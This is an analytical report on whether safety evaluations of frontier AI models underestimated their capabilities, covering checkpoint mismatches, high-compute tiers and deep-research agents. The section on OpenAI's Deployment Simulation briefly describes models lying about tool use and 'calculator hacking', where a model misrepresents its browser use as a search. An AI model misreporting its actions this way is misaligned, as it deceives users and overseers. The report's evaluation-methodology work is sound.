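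Bowen and colleagues showed with real models how much measurements of knowledge and refusal can differ. They first tested four models on about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that models almost never refuse. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70–75% correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. GPT-4o complied with half of them and the other three models with 10–15%, though these rates are rough because there were only 39 requests. A report on refusals alone would have put o1 alongside Gemini, although o1 answered far more of the chemistry questions correctly.

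The scoring method can also hide a difference between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) discusses a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. OpenAI's report on o3 gave o1 and o3 the same score, 59%, when they had to choose one right answer from a list. SecureBio, which wrote the test, later required them to pick out every right answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. Because the second version was harder, the drop from 59% to 44% doesn't show that o3 became worse after release. The easier version may have hidden o3's improvement over o1.

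Reed and colleagues checked the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against a published list of what such reports should contain. None of the three, which were among the most detailed reports available in spring 2025, fully described how the testers had elicited the model's performance. *Audit Cards* (2025) found similar omissions in evaluation reports more generally. Most of those reports left out how much access the evaluators had to the model.

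AI Lab Watch concluded that public information was not enough to systematically analyze how companies elicited their models' capabilities. In one of its examples, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. In another, Anthropic measured 0.21 for one version of Claude Sonnet on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, while METR had measured 0.51 for the same version. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but did not explain why.

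AI Lab Watch also claimed that companies, overall, substantially understate their models' abilities. That claim is hard to reconcile with its statement that systematic analysis is impossible. It described its examples as cherry-picked, so they show that large errors happen, but not how often.

In its 2026 playbook, OpenAI asks outside evaluators to publish much of the missing information, including the scaffold, the token budget and the number of attempts. It also asks them to note if performance was still rising at the largest budget they tried, as it was in a cyber test by Britain's AI Security Institute. This should make later comparisons easier, but it does not supply the details missing from reports in 2024 and 2025. For the models in those reports, the best evidence comes from groups that ran the same tasks under both an older and a newer setup.

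### OpenAI's check of forecasts against real use

A developer can get around some of these problems because it sees how people use its models. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method called Deployment Simulation. OpenAI takes real conversations with an existing model, removes the last reply and has the unreleased model write a new one. An automatic grader counts unwanted behaviour, such as lying about using a tool, to forecast how often it will occur. After release, OpenAI runs the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compares the actual rate with the forecast.

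OpenAI tested this on about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5-series models from August 2025 to March 2026. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, such as predicting that a behaviour would occur 15 times in 100,000 replies when it occurred 10 times.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives a more mixed picture. In 13 cases, the frequency of a kind of forbidden content changed by at least half. The method predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and OpenAI's usual tests did so in 7. But for GPT-5.4 the method was no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate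 was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

Most of the largest errors arose because the simulated software differed from the real software, for example in how its tools behaved. Changes in what users asked mattered less, since the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect simulation. OpenAI therefore had trouble reproducing the surrounding software even though it had access to both the model and the real product.

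Deployment Simulation measures a model's tendencies, whereas the gap concerns its abilities. OpenAI says the method could in principle forecast any property of a deployed model, but abilities would be harder to forecast. A grader can often see that a reply is deceptive, but most real conversations have no answer key to show whether the model solved a hard problem. The main study also left out the places where new scaffolds are most likely to appear: business customers, the programming product Codex, and the API, which outside developers use to connect their own software to the model. OpenAI also says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, which would probably include most attempts at serious misuse by skilled people.

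### Where the three views disagree

Those who think tests understated the models, those who think the gap was small and those who think nobody can measure it disagree about several matters of fact:

- How much does a better scaffold add once a developer has trained a model to use tools? METR found little with GPT-4, while Chan expected substantial gains for o1.
- How far do scores keep rising when users spend more on inference than the testers did? Ord thought they could rise a long way, while the commenter in the 2025 debate expected more modest returns.
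- Do agents fail at messy work because nobody has drawn out the ability, or because they lack it? METR counts their poor real-world performance as a further reason for confidence, but better elicitation could remove it.
- Did testers examine the same version that customers received?
- Did any improvement after release take a model past a danger threshold, or were the margins wide enough to absorb it?
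- For how many models do the published reports include the scaffold, the budget and a score unaffected by refusals? If there are only a few, neither a large gap nor a small one can be the general rule on present evidence.

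## Whether the version tested was the version released

OpenAI released o1 and its system card on December 5, 2024. Dylan Patel, an AI industry analyst, wrote on social media that o1 was worse than o1-preview in many ways on OpenAI's own benchmarks. He suspected that OpenAI had compressed the model too much or cut its thinking time. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon said instead that OpenAI had not run some of those benchmarks on the version it released.

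### Which versions OpenAI and METR tested

Mowshowitz quoted the exchange in his newsletter. Roon wrote that OpenAI had run the tests behind the risk ratings on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions, and that the released o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way". Roon said progress was so rapid that OpenAI had to write system cards more often, and added that the tests were meant more to certify that a model was not dangerous than to show off its abilities.

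Testing a weaker checkpoint is a poor way to rule out dangerous capabilities in the released model. The released model may succeed at a task the checkpoint failed, unless the checkpoint fell short by a wide margin.

Mowshowitz asked OpenAI on December 11 which parts of the system card described the released o1 or o1 pro, and two days later he had received no substantive answer. He assumed that OpenAI had run another round of risk tests on the final model, but could not confirm it.

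Mowshowitz also concluded that, apart from the outside testers' reports, almost nothing in the card was about the released o1. Roon had said this only about some benchmarks and the risk tests. The o1 in the card was much worse than o1-preview at resisting one academic set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Mowshowitz attributed this to the older checkpoint too, but Roon's remarks don't settle whether he was right.

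Because METR's results were so strong, Mowshowitz at first assumed that METR had tested the final o1. Chan corrected him, saying that METR had an earlier checkpoint, not the released o1 or o1 pro, and that the system card disclosed this. The checkpoint's age cannot explain why METR's tests showed so much more improvement than OpenAI's, unless METR received a later checkpoint than OpenAI used. That makes Mowshowitz's other suspicion, poor elicitation, more plausible.

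Later scores support Roon's claim that customers got a better model than o1-preview. VentureBeat's *OpenAI opens its most powerful model o1 up to third party developers* reports that the version OpenAI gave developers on December 17 scored 48.9% on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with 41.3% for o1-preview. These scores do not show how much better that version was than the checkpoint used in the risk tests.

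Small differences between published scores may not mean that the model changed. OpenAI put o1-preview's AIME score at 44.6% in September, and VentureBeat gave it as 42% in December. The model was the same, so the difference probably came from the questions or settings.

### The American and British evaluation

The American and British AI safety institutes were more open about which version they tested. In their joint report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) write that they tested "a pre-deployment version of o1" and that an updated version might give different results. Elsewhere they describe it as a version released on December 5, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report. Besides having trouble with tools, their version formatted some answers badly and lacked some of the safety measures planned for the public version.

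The institutes tested o1 on hacking, biology, and software and AI development. In most tests, o1 worked as an agent in a simple loop. At each step, software sent the model the task description, a list of tools and a record of its actions so far. The model replied with a command, and the software ran it in an isolated environment and added the result to the next prompt. The tools included a command line, Python and a file editor. In the hacking tests, o1 also had a program for taking apart compiled software.

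The institutes ran practice tasks, read the logs, corrected prompts and ran the full set. They then fixed some of the remaining faults and ran everything again. They compared o1 with o1-preview, GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Test | o1 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 hacking challenges, ten attempts each | 45% | 35% |
| US: the same challenges, single attempts | 35% | 30% |
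| UK: "technical non-expert" hacking challenges, ten attempts each | 79% | 90% |
| UK: "apprentice" hacking challenges, ten attempts each | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models, average score | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering, single attempts | 50% | 67% |
| UK: machine learning, single attempts | 2% | 2% |
| UK: general reasoning, single attempts | 57% | 58% |

Most of these differences are within the margin of error. The clearest sign of a new ability was in the American hacking tests, where o1 solved 18 challenges and the best other model solved 14. The 18 included three cryptography challenges that no other model solved. Of these, o1 solved one in all ten attempts, another in three and the third in only one. Each attempt could last 100 messages, and o1 was still solving more challenges near that limit, when the other models had mostly stopped solving new ones.

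The apprentice row has two figures for o1 because the technical report's summary gives 46%, while its results section and NIST's overview give 36%. No whole number of successes on the 13 apprentice challenges comes to 36%. That figure may be o1's score for finding vulnerabilities alone, which was also 36%. Anyone who used this result as a baseline could misstate the gap by ten points, whichever version they tested later.

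Some of o1's low scores seem to result from faulty tool use. One British task asked models to answer questions with tools that might be broken, and to notice when they were. On single attempts, o1 succeeded 24% of the time and o1-preview 73%. But on a set of fairly hard questions that involved browsing the web, o1 scored 44% and o1-preview 33%. A weakness at spotting broken tools would produce the same pattern, so the scores alone can't show whether a later version would have done better. UK AISI had also debugged its software agent on practice runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which may have put o1 at a disadvantage.

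Only US AISI published biology results. It used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Without tools, o1 did worse than human experts on every set except one about reading tables. With Python and bioinformatics software, it came close to the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. On 33 questions about cloning DNA, o1 with these tools matched the experts when the testers took its most common answer from 20 attempts. When US AISI removed the answer choices from some of the sequence questions, o1 generally did worse, though many of its wrong answers were off by only one.

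The institutes acknowledged that their tests might have missed some of what o1 could do. They expected users to discover techniques that would improve its performance, and they had spent far less on each task than it would cost to hire a person. UK AISI tried only one agent design in its hacking tests and said that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities. US AISI said that without laboratory studies of human volunteers it remained uncertain what the biology scores meant for real risks.

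### The o3 preview and the released o3

With OpenAI's next major model, o3, the version tested before release did better than the one customers received. OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, with very high scores on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

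*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, reports results for an early version of o3, now called o3-preview. On 100 private puzzles, o3-preview scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At medium it returned answers to only 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the rest as wrong, so it could have scored at most 60% if it had answered them all.

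The high setting timed out on most of the 100 puzzles. It answered 37 and got 82% of them right, but ARC Prize warned that these were probably the easier ones. That is about 30 right answers, so the score on all 100 could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%. ARC Prize had a usable result by June, when it published *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*.

| Version and setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle |
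|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 (estimate) |
| o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $26 (estimate) |
| Released o3, high | 60.8% | $0.50 |
| Released o3, medium | 53% | not stated |
| Released o3, low | 41% | not stated |

For April, ARC Prize published costs only for the harder ARC-AGI-2: $1.22 per puzzle at low and $2.52 at medium, with scores below 3%.

The costs for o3-preview are estimates because OpenAI never sold it. ARC Prize multiplied the number of tokens by the price of a similar product, and has since changed which product it uses. In BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*, ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop calls the price of o1-pro a closer comparison but "still a proxy". At that price, each puzzle would have cost about $200 with six samples and about $34,000 with 1,024. The figures in the table use the later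 and much lower price of o3-pro. The token counts are more certain, at about 335,000 per puzzle with six samples and 57 million with 1,024.

At its high setting, the released model scored about 15 points below one of December's two scores and about 27 points below the other. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from o3-preview, was tuned for chat and products, and offered less inference compute than o3-preview had used. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said in a livestream that the company had optimised the released version more for speed and real-world use, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

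Training may also explain part of the drop. OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles, and said it had not directly trained the released model on them. The 100 test puzzles were different, so this was not necessarily contamination, but practice on similar puzzles could still have raised the score. ARC Prize could not tell how much the practice helped because it had no version without this training to compare.

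Something similar happened on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. OpenAI claimed in December that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that the research institute Epoch AI got a lower score from the released model in April. This comparison is less exact, because one version of the test had 180 problems and the other had 290.

### Separating a change of version from a change in use

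Let T be the score of the tested version, R the score of the released version on the same test with the same settings, and U the score of the released version as people actually run it. Then

gap = U − T = (R − T) + (U − R)

The first part, R − T, is the effect of the checkpoint mismatch. The second part, U − R, is what users add. The late-2024 fear was only about the second part.

For o1's risk tests, Roon said that the released version scored higher than the tested one but gave no figures. If a user later got a much better score from o1, it would be unclear how much of the improvement was already in the model at release. For o3 on ARC-AGI, nobody outside OpenAI could test the released model at the settings used in December, because the product did not offer them. The drop of 15 or 27 points therefore combines the effects of a different model, different training and less computing.

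The best evidence about inference compute in this case comes from o3-preview alone. When ARC Prize gave the same model 172 times as much compute on the same puzzles, its score rose by about 12 points. But this was a pre-release result on puzzles, at a price few users would pay, so it is weak evidence about whether ordinary users could push a released model past a danger threshold.

Testing an earlier checkpoint is sometimes hard to avoid, since tests take time and developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before release. OpenAI's mistake with o1 was to present the results as o1's without making clear which version each test had used. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, published the next month, was clearer. It lists two checkpoints and states that the risk recommendations from outside testers and two persuasion tests came from the "near-final" one, while all other results came from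 the launched model. OpenAI called the changes between the two small and judged the earlier results still valid.

Outside testers still received unfinished versions. METR got an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release in February 2025. In April, according to The Decoder, a former technical employee of OpenAI told the Financial Times that testing checkpoints instead of final models was bad practice, while the company said the two were nearly identical. The company's claim fits its description of o3-mini, but not Roon's account of o1. OpenAI could check the claim for any model by repeating a few of the tests on the released version and publishing both scores.

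## What high-compute subscriptions added

A developer can test the exact version of a model it releases and still sell that version at several levels of inference compute. Between December 2024 and August 2025, OpenAI, xAI and Google each offered a tier with more compute than their standard models. Tiers are the simplest way for a model in use to outperform the results in its system card, because customers only have to pay more and wait longer.

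### How a tier turns compute into better answers

A high-compute tier can let the model write a longer chain of reasoning, or it can run several attempts in parallel. With parallel attempts, software must then pick one answer or merge several into a new one. Developers rarely say exactly what their tiers do. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* says only that o1 pro mode used more compute "to think harder".

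Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* reports two scores for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, on the 500 software faults in SWE-bench Verified. In the standard setup, the model had a command line and a file editor, and it fixed 72.5% of the faults. For the second score, Anthropic had the model make several parallel attempts at each fault, discarded any that broke the tests visible in the software's repository, and used a scoring model to choose the best of the rest. This raised the score to 79.4%. The selection did not use the hidden tests that determine whether a fix counts.

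The difference is 6.9 points, or about 35 more faults fixed by the same model. Another way to express it is as the share of the original failures that the extra compute removed:

share of failures removed = (U − T) / (100 − T)

With more compute, Claude Opus 4's score rose from 72.5% to 79.4%, which closed a quarter of the gap to 100%. The cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 gained slightly more, going from 72.7% to 80.2%, so with parallel attempts it beat Opus 4's standard score.

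Anthropic did not sell this setting. Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* called the presentation arguably misleading, because the higher scores came from a version that users could not access. But a competent customer could have rebuilt most of that version, since anyone can run a model repeatedly and check its fixes against a repository's visible tests. Only the scoring model was private. A tester who used only the standard setup could therefore have reported a score several points below what customers could achieve.

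### o1 pro and reliability

OpenAI launched o1 pro mode in December 2024 as part of ChatGPT Pro, a $200 monthly plan. In GoTranscript's *OpenAI Launches O1 Model and ChatGPT Pro Tier (Full Transcript)*, one presenter says that pro mode does "even a little bit better" than o1 on the hardest problems, and that the boosts "may look small". OpenAI put more emphasis on reliability, meaning correct answers in four out of four attempts.

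On the 2024 AIME, *Higher Reasoning* gives these scores:

| Scoring method | o1 | o1 pro mode |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempts | 78% | 86% |
| Right four times out of four | 67% | 80% |

A more reliable model does not necessarily solve harder problems. If o1 always solved 65% of the problems, solved another 25% half the time and never solved the remaining 10%, it would score about 78% on single attempts. Its four-out-of-four score would be 65 + 25 × (1/2)^4, or about 67%. If pro mode always solved 78% of the problems, solved 12% two-thirds of the time and still never solved the last 10%, it would score 86% on single attempts and about 80% on four out of four.

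These invented cases reproduce all four of OpenAI's figures, even though pro mode solves no problem in them that o1 could not. Some cases in which pro mode does solve new problems would also reproduce the figures, so the published scores don't establish whether it did.

Voting among parallel attempts can easily produce this kind of improvement. If a model is right half the time and its wrong answers vary, the right answer will nearly always get the most votes.

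In the example, ordinary o1 would solve 88% of the problems at least once in four tries, while pro mode solves 86% in one try. ChatGPT Pro included unlimited use of o1, so a subscriber who could recognise a right answer might have gained little from pro mode. Reliability matters more to someone who can't check the answers, such as a novice following laboratory instructions.

OpenAI's launch page includes no safety tests of pro mode, and Mowshowitz could not get the company to say which parts of o1's system card applied to pro mode.

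### o3-pro and the choice of baseline

OpenAI replaced o1-pro with o3-pro on June 10, 2025. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the company said o3-pro used the same model as o3 but thought for longer, and that reviewers preferred its answers in every category tested. InfoQ (2025) reports that o3-pro also beat o3 and o1-pro on the four-out-of-four test.

On single attempts, o3-pro scored slightly higher than o3. OpenAI reported 93% versus 90% on the 2024 AIME and 85% versus 81% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Both comparisons used o3 at its medium reasoning setting, although OpenAI also offered a high setting.

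Epoch AI's *o3-pro* suggests that the tier's advantage depends on which o3 setting it is compared with. It gives o3-pro 147 on an index that combines many benchmarks, the same score as the OpenAI model released on April 16, evidently o3. On a test of understanding long stories, o3-pro scored 97% to that model's 89%, but on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles it scored 59% to the model's 61%. ARC Prize also got 61% from o3 at its high setting, so a tester who had already used that setting might have missed very little by not testing o3-pro, except on tasks with long texts.

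For o3-pro's safety results, OpenAI relied on the system card for o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025), which it had published eight weeks before releasing o3-pro. This is easier to defend than its handling of o1 pro, since it was at least clear which model the card covered. But OpenAI had already described its models as close to a danger threshold in biology, where a few extra points on a test matter most.

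### Grok 4 Heavy and its missing safety tests

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, together with a tier called Grok 4 Heavy. In xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company attributes Heavy's performance to parallel compute, which lets the system consider several hypotheses at once. Its demonstration shows three agents working for ten minutes. Musk described a step that goes beyond voting: when an agent works out the trick to a problem, it shares the solution with the others, and they "compare notes and yield an answer", as Built In's *With Grok 4, Elon Musk Promises a Smarter, More Capable AI* quotes him.

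This could help with problems that most attempts get wrong, provided that the other agents recognise the good idea. Voting would discard it.

The best-known comparison uses Humanity's Last Exam, which Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* describes as 2,500 questions written by nearly 1,000 experts in more than 100 disciplines. Grok 4 scored 25.4% without tools and 38.6% with them. Grok 4 Heavy scored 44.4%, but sources disagree on whether it used tools. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* says it did not, which would make the gain 19 points. Weights & Biases' *xAI launches Grok 4* says it did, which would make the gain about 6 points. The second account is more likely to be right, because xAI labelled its chart for the full exam as using Python and internet tools.

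xAI also advertised a score of 50.7% for Heavy, but this was on the exam's text-only questions. Setting it beside Grok 4's 38.6% on the full exam would double the apparent gain. And since the models could search the internet, contamination may have raised any of the scores with tools.

Grok 4 Heavy failed only about 9% fewer questions than Grok 4 on this exam, while o1 pro failed 36% fewer than o1 on the AIME. The tests and methods differ, but we would expect this difference if extra attempts mainly help on problems that a model already solves some of the time.

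xAI published no safety tests at launch for either version. As Fortune (2025) pointed out a week later, the company had signed commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024 that included disclosing its models' capabilities and the results of risk assessments. xAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether a system card existed.

Six weeks after the launch, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reported results for the standard model but did not mention Heavy. With its safeguards removed, the API version of Grok 4 scored 60% on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments and the web version scored 71%, compared with 22% for human experts. The API version also solved 43% of a set of 40 hacking challenges without guidance. xAI considered Grok 4's biological abilities its greatest concern and added filters for biological and chemical weapons to all its products.

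The 11-point difference between two versions of the same model is larger than Heavy's likely gain on Humanity's Last Exam, and xAI did not explain it. When SecureBio, which wrote the virology test, ran Grok 4 on the text-only questions that xAI used, the model scored only 46%. Because the standard model's score was so uncertain, nobody outside xAI could say how much Heavy added in biology.

xAI's later reporting was a little more explicit about such settings. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes that model's multi-agent capabilities and notes that it can run in two modes.

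### Deep Think and the biological warning threshold

Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on August 1, 2025 with its own card, which makes it the best-documented of the five tiers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) compares it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on four ordinary benchmarks, all without tools:

| Benchmark | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 21.6% | 34.8% |
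| 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 31.6% | 60.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 74.2% | 87.6% |

These gains of 11 to 29 points are much larger than those of the other tiers, but Deep Think differed from Gemini 2.5 Pro in more than how long it ran. Google had also trained it further, using new reinforcement learning techniques that drew on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data, and had given it access to a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems.

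Giving the older Gemini 2.5 Pro many attempts at the olympiad problems was not enough to match Deep Think. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6% when testers generated 32 attempts and selected from them (best-of-32), while Deep Think scored 60.7% in a single run. The rest of the gain could come from the further training or from a better way of combining attempts. To separate the two, Google would have to test the further-trained model without parallel thinking, and the card has no such result.

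Google DeepMind tests models against critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a significant risk of severe harm. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, a model reaches the first level if it greatly increases a poorly resourced attacker's ability to cause mass casualties. The company also sets lower alert thresholds. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) explains that if a model stays below an alert threshold, that result should give confidence that models developed before the next regular round of tests will not reach the critical level.

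In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but not the one for chemical and biological risks. In August, Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical and biological risks. Google DeepMind could not rule out that Deep Think had also reached the critical level, and released it with extra safeguards.

So the Deep Think tier came nearer the danger level, and the safety buffer may have been too small. Deep Think was released only about four months after the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the earlier assessment was based on. However, Google DeepMind had also planned to run extra tests after any exceptional jump in capabilities, and it did so here.

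The change cannot be attributed to inference compute alone, because Deep Think also had further training and Google DeepMind examined it more closely than it had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro. Eight internal and seven external experts tried to use Deep Think for particular attack scenarios and judged that it gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. This exercise, together with the model's general capabilities, was the main reason for the new assessment. Gemini 2.5 Pro might have looked more dangerous under the same scrutiny.

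Deep Think also beat the earlier Gemini models on all the multiple-choice tests in biology and chemistry, which is some evidence of a real improvement. Its answers to the same open-ended questions were often more detailed and sometimes more accurate, but it still did not consistently get through all the difficult steps. Early results from outside testers included mistakes that only an expert would notice, which limits its value to a novice.

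In hacking, the change was smaller. Deep Think solved 3 of the 13 hardest challenges, compared with 1 for the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and remained below the critical levels. On the AI research tasks in RE-Bench, Deep Think averaged 0.96 and the March model 0.73, according to their model cards. Yet Google DeepMind described Deep Think as broadly similar to Gemini 2.5 Pro on these tasks. A later version of the standard model had probably already made up most of the difference, so comparing Deep Think with the March model may overstate what the high-compute tier added.

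Google DeepMind ran its risk tests on a preliminary version of Deep Think, with a slightly different prompt and different settings for handling long answers. It did not believe these differences affected the results. Google also had a slower system that took hours on each olympiad problem and reached gold-medal standard, while the public tier reached only bronze. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reports that Google gave the slower system to a select group of mathematicians and researchers. Paying customers therefore did not have access to the most compute that Google could usefully apply.

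### GPT-5 pro and partial retesting

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Subscribers to the Pro plan also got GPT-5 pro, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes as a version with extended reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) specifies that GPT-5 pro is the main reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, in a setting that uses parallel compute. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 pro scored 88.4% on GPQA without tools, about 3 points above o3-pro. Because the two use different underlying models, this difference does not measure what the tier added.

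OpenAI did not rerun its general safety tests, such as those for forbidden content and deception, on GPT-5 pro because it considered the results for gpt-5-thinking "strong proxies". It did run its biological tests on GPT-5 pro, explaining that parallel compute could raise some scores and that the model was already near the threshold for high risk.

The results do not suggest a large jump in biology. OpenAI used five tests, and on three of them it named another system as the best performer:

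- ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, did best at finding errors in published laboratory procedures.
- The older o3 did best on multiple-choice questions about hands-on knowledge.
- The standard gpt-5-thinking did best at troubleshooting unpublished procedures, one point ahead of o3.

GPT-5 pro therefore did not outscore a model four months older on the second test or its standard version on the third. In the test of published procedures, every model fell below the median expert score of 42%.

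The high-compute tier did not change the risk rating. OpenAI's precautionary high rating in biology and chemistry covered gpt-5-thinking with or without parallel compute, so the stronger safeguards applied in both cases.

OpenAI's discussion of its own hacking tests covers gpt-5-thinking and its smaller version, but not GPT-5 pro. This omission matters less because OpenAI ran each hacking challenge at least 16 times and reported pass@12, which counts a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. A single use of a high-compute tier might do no better, unless its agents can together solve challenges that none could solve alone.

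OpenAI's risk tests went beyond the product in one respect, using a setting for longer responses than customers could select through the API.

### How far the tiers exceeded the tests

The high-compute tiers did better than the standard models on many ordinary benchmarks. Tiers that seem to have run the same underlying model mostly gained 3 to 8 points on single attempts, and o3-pro had almost no overall advantage over o3 at its high setting. Deep Think gained more, but it also had further training. These figures do not strictly measure the gap defined at the start, because they come from mathematics, science and programming benchmarks instead of the dangerous-capability tests in the system cards. The published results for o1 pro, o3-pro and Grok 4 Heavy do not include those tests, so the size of the gap on them is unknown.

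A later comparison outside OpenAI also found small gains. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 in six settings. Moving from the lightest to the heaviest of the four standard settings roughly doubled the compute but made no clear difference to accuracy. The top Pro setting scored 63.1%, about 4 points above the lightest standard setting, and took 6.8 times as long to answer. Some of that gain may be due to chance, since the margins of error for the top Pro setting and the heaviest standard setting overlapped.

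By mid-2025, several models were so close to a danger threshold in biology that a few points could decide their rating, but high-compute tiers were not the main cause. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all began saying that year that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities. For OpenAI and xAI, the concern already applied to their standard models.

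Developers could settle the question by running their most important tests on the high-compute tier. A LessWrong post, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, criticised OpenAI for releasing a later top system without publishing such results. A correction to the post acknowledged that OpenAI had considered the issue in the GPT-5 system card, but the post maintained that outsiders could not tell whether the newer system also needed separate tests, or whether OpenAI had run them privately.

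In 2026, OpenAI did publish separate biological results for one tier, GPT-5.5 Pro. In its system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI listed both models' scores and noted that Pro ran with roughly ten times the inference budget. It expected Pro to do better in some areas, including virology, for which it had not specifically trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

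## What deep-research agents added

High-compute tiers gave a model more time to answer. Deep research, which OpenAI began selling on February 2, 2025, also let the model search the web. It spends 5 to 30 minutes reading web pages, images and PDFs, runs Python code if needed, and writes a report with citations. Subscribers to the $200 Pro plan got up to 100 queries a month.

OpenAI's deep research ran on an early version of o3 that the company had trained further for browsing. The training used reinforcement learning on research tasks, some with known answers and others with marking schemes, and another model graded the results. *Introducing deep research* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the model scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 9.1% for o1. OpenAI had released o1 less than two months earlier, so the gain at first looked like what safety researchers had feared.

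### Tests before launch, system card after

OpenAI did not publish a system card with deep research. Mowshowitz's *We're in Deep Research* (2025) quotes Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, who found the company's safety statements very vague. Brundage could not tell whether OpenAI had so far run only automated tests, or whether it would withdraw the product if later tests showed a high risk.

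The day after the launch, OpenAI added a note to its announcement saying it had run its risk tests and governance reviews on the early version of o3 and rated it medium risk. OpenAI said it had also tested the added risks of browsing, and would publish a system card when it opened deep research to the cheaper Plus plan. It did both on February 25, 23 days after the launch.

OpenAI says it ran the tests before the launch and published the results afterward. Its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) repeats this, but adds that the company did more human and automated testing for some risks before the wider release. The card does not date the individual results, so some of the published scores may come from after the launch.

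OpenAI told Mowshowitz that it tests a model before even a limited release, but feels obliged to publish safety information only when the model reaches Plus, free or API users. He replied that anyone can pay $200, so restricting a model to Pro subscribers does little to prevent the most serious misuse. He thought the launch went against the spirit of the safety promises companies had made at the White House and in Seoul.

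The delay also left outsiders with only an overall rating to compare with the product's performance for 23 days. They did not know that OpenAI had rated deep research medium in all four risk categories. It was the first OpenAI model rated medium in cybersecurity, where o1 had been rated low.

Mowshowitz also wanted OpenAI to include deep research in all its risk tests of new models, because people combine products. OpenAI had published the system card for o3-mini two days before launching deep research, apparently without letting o3-mini use deep research in the tests. Mowshowitz quotes one user, Paul Calcraft, who had failed to solve a computer graphics problem with o1 pro alone but more or less solved it by giving o1 pro the results of deep research. An o1 model therefore did better with a tool that appeared after its release, though this is only one person's report about one problem.

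### Hacking scores and answers found online

OpenAI tested deep research on more than 100 public hacking challenges, in which the model has to find a secret string, or "flag", hidden in a vulnerable system. The model had a Linux computer with common hacking tools. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times, with and without web access. It reported pass@12, as well as single-attempt scores for the model with browsing.

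| Level of challenge | No browsing, pass@12 | Browsing, pass@12 | Browsing, single attempts | Browsing, single attempts, hints removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| Collegiate | 55% | 91% | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% | 29.6% | 17.7% |

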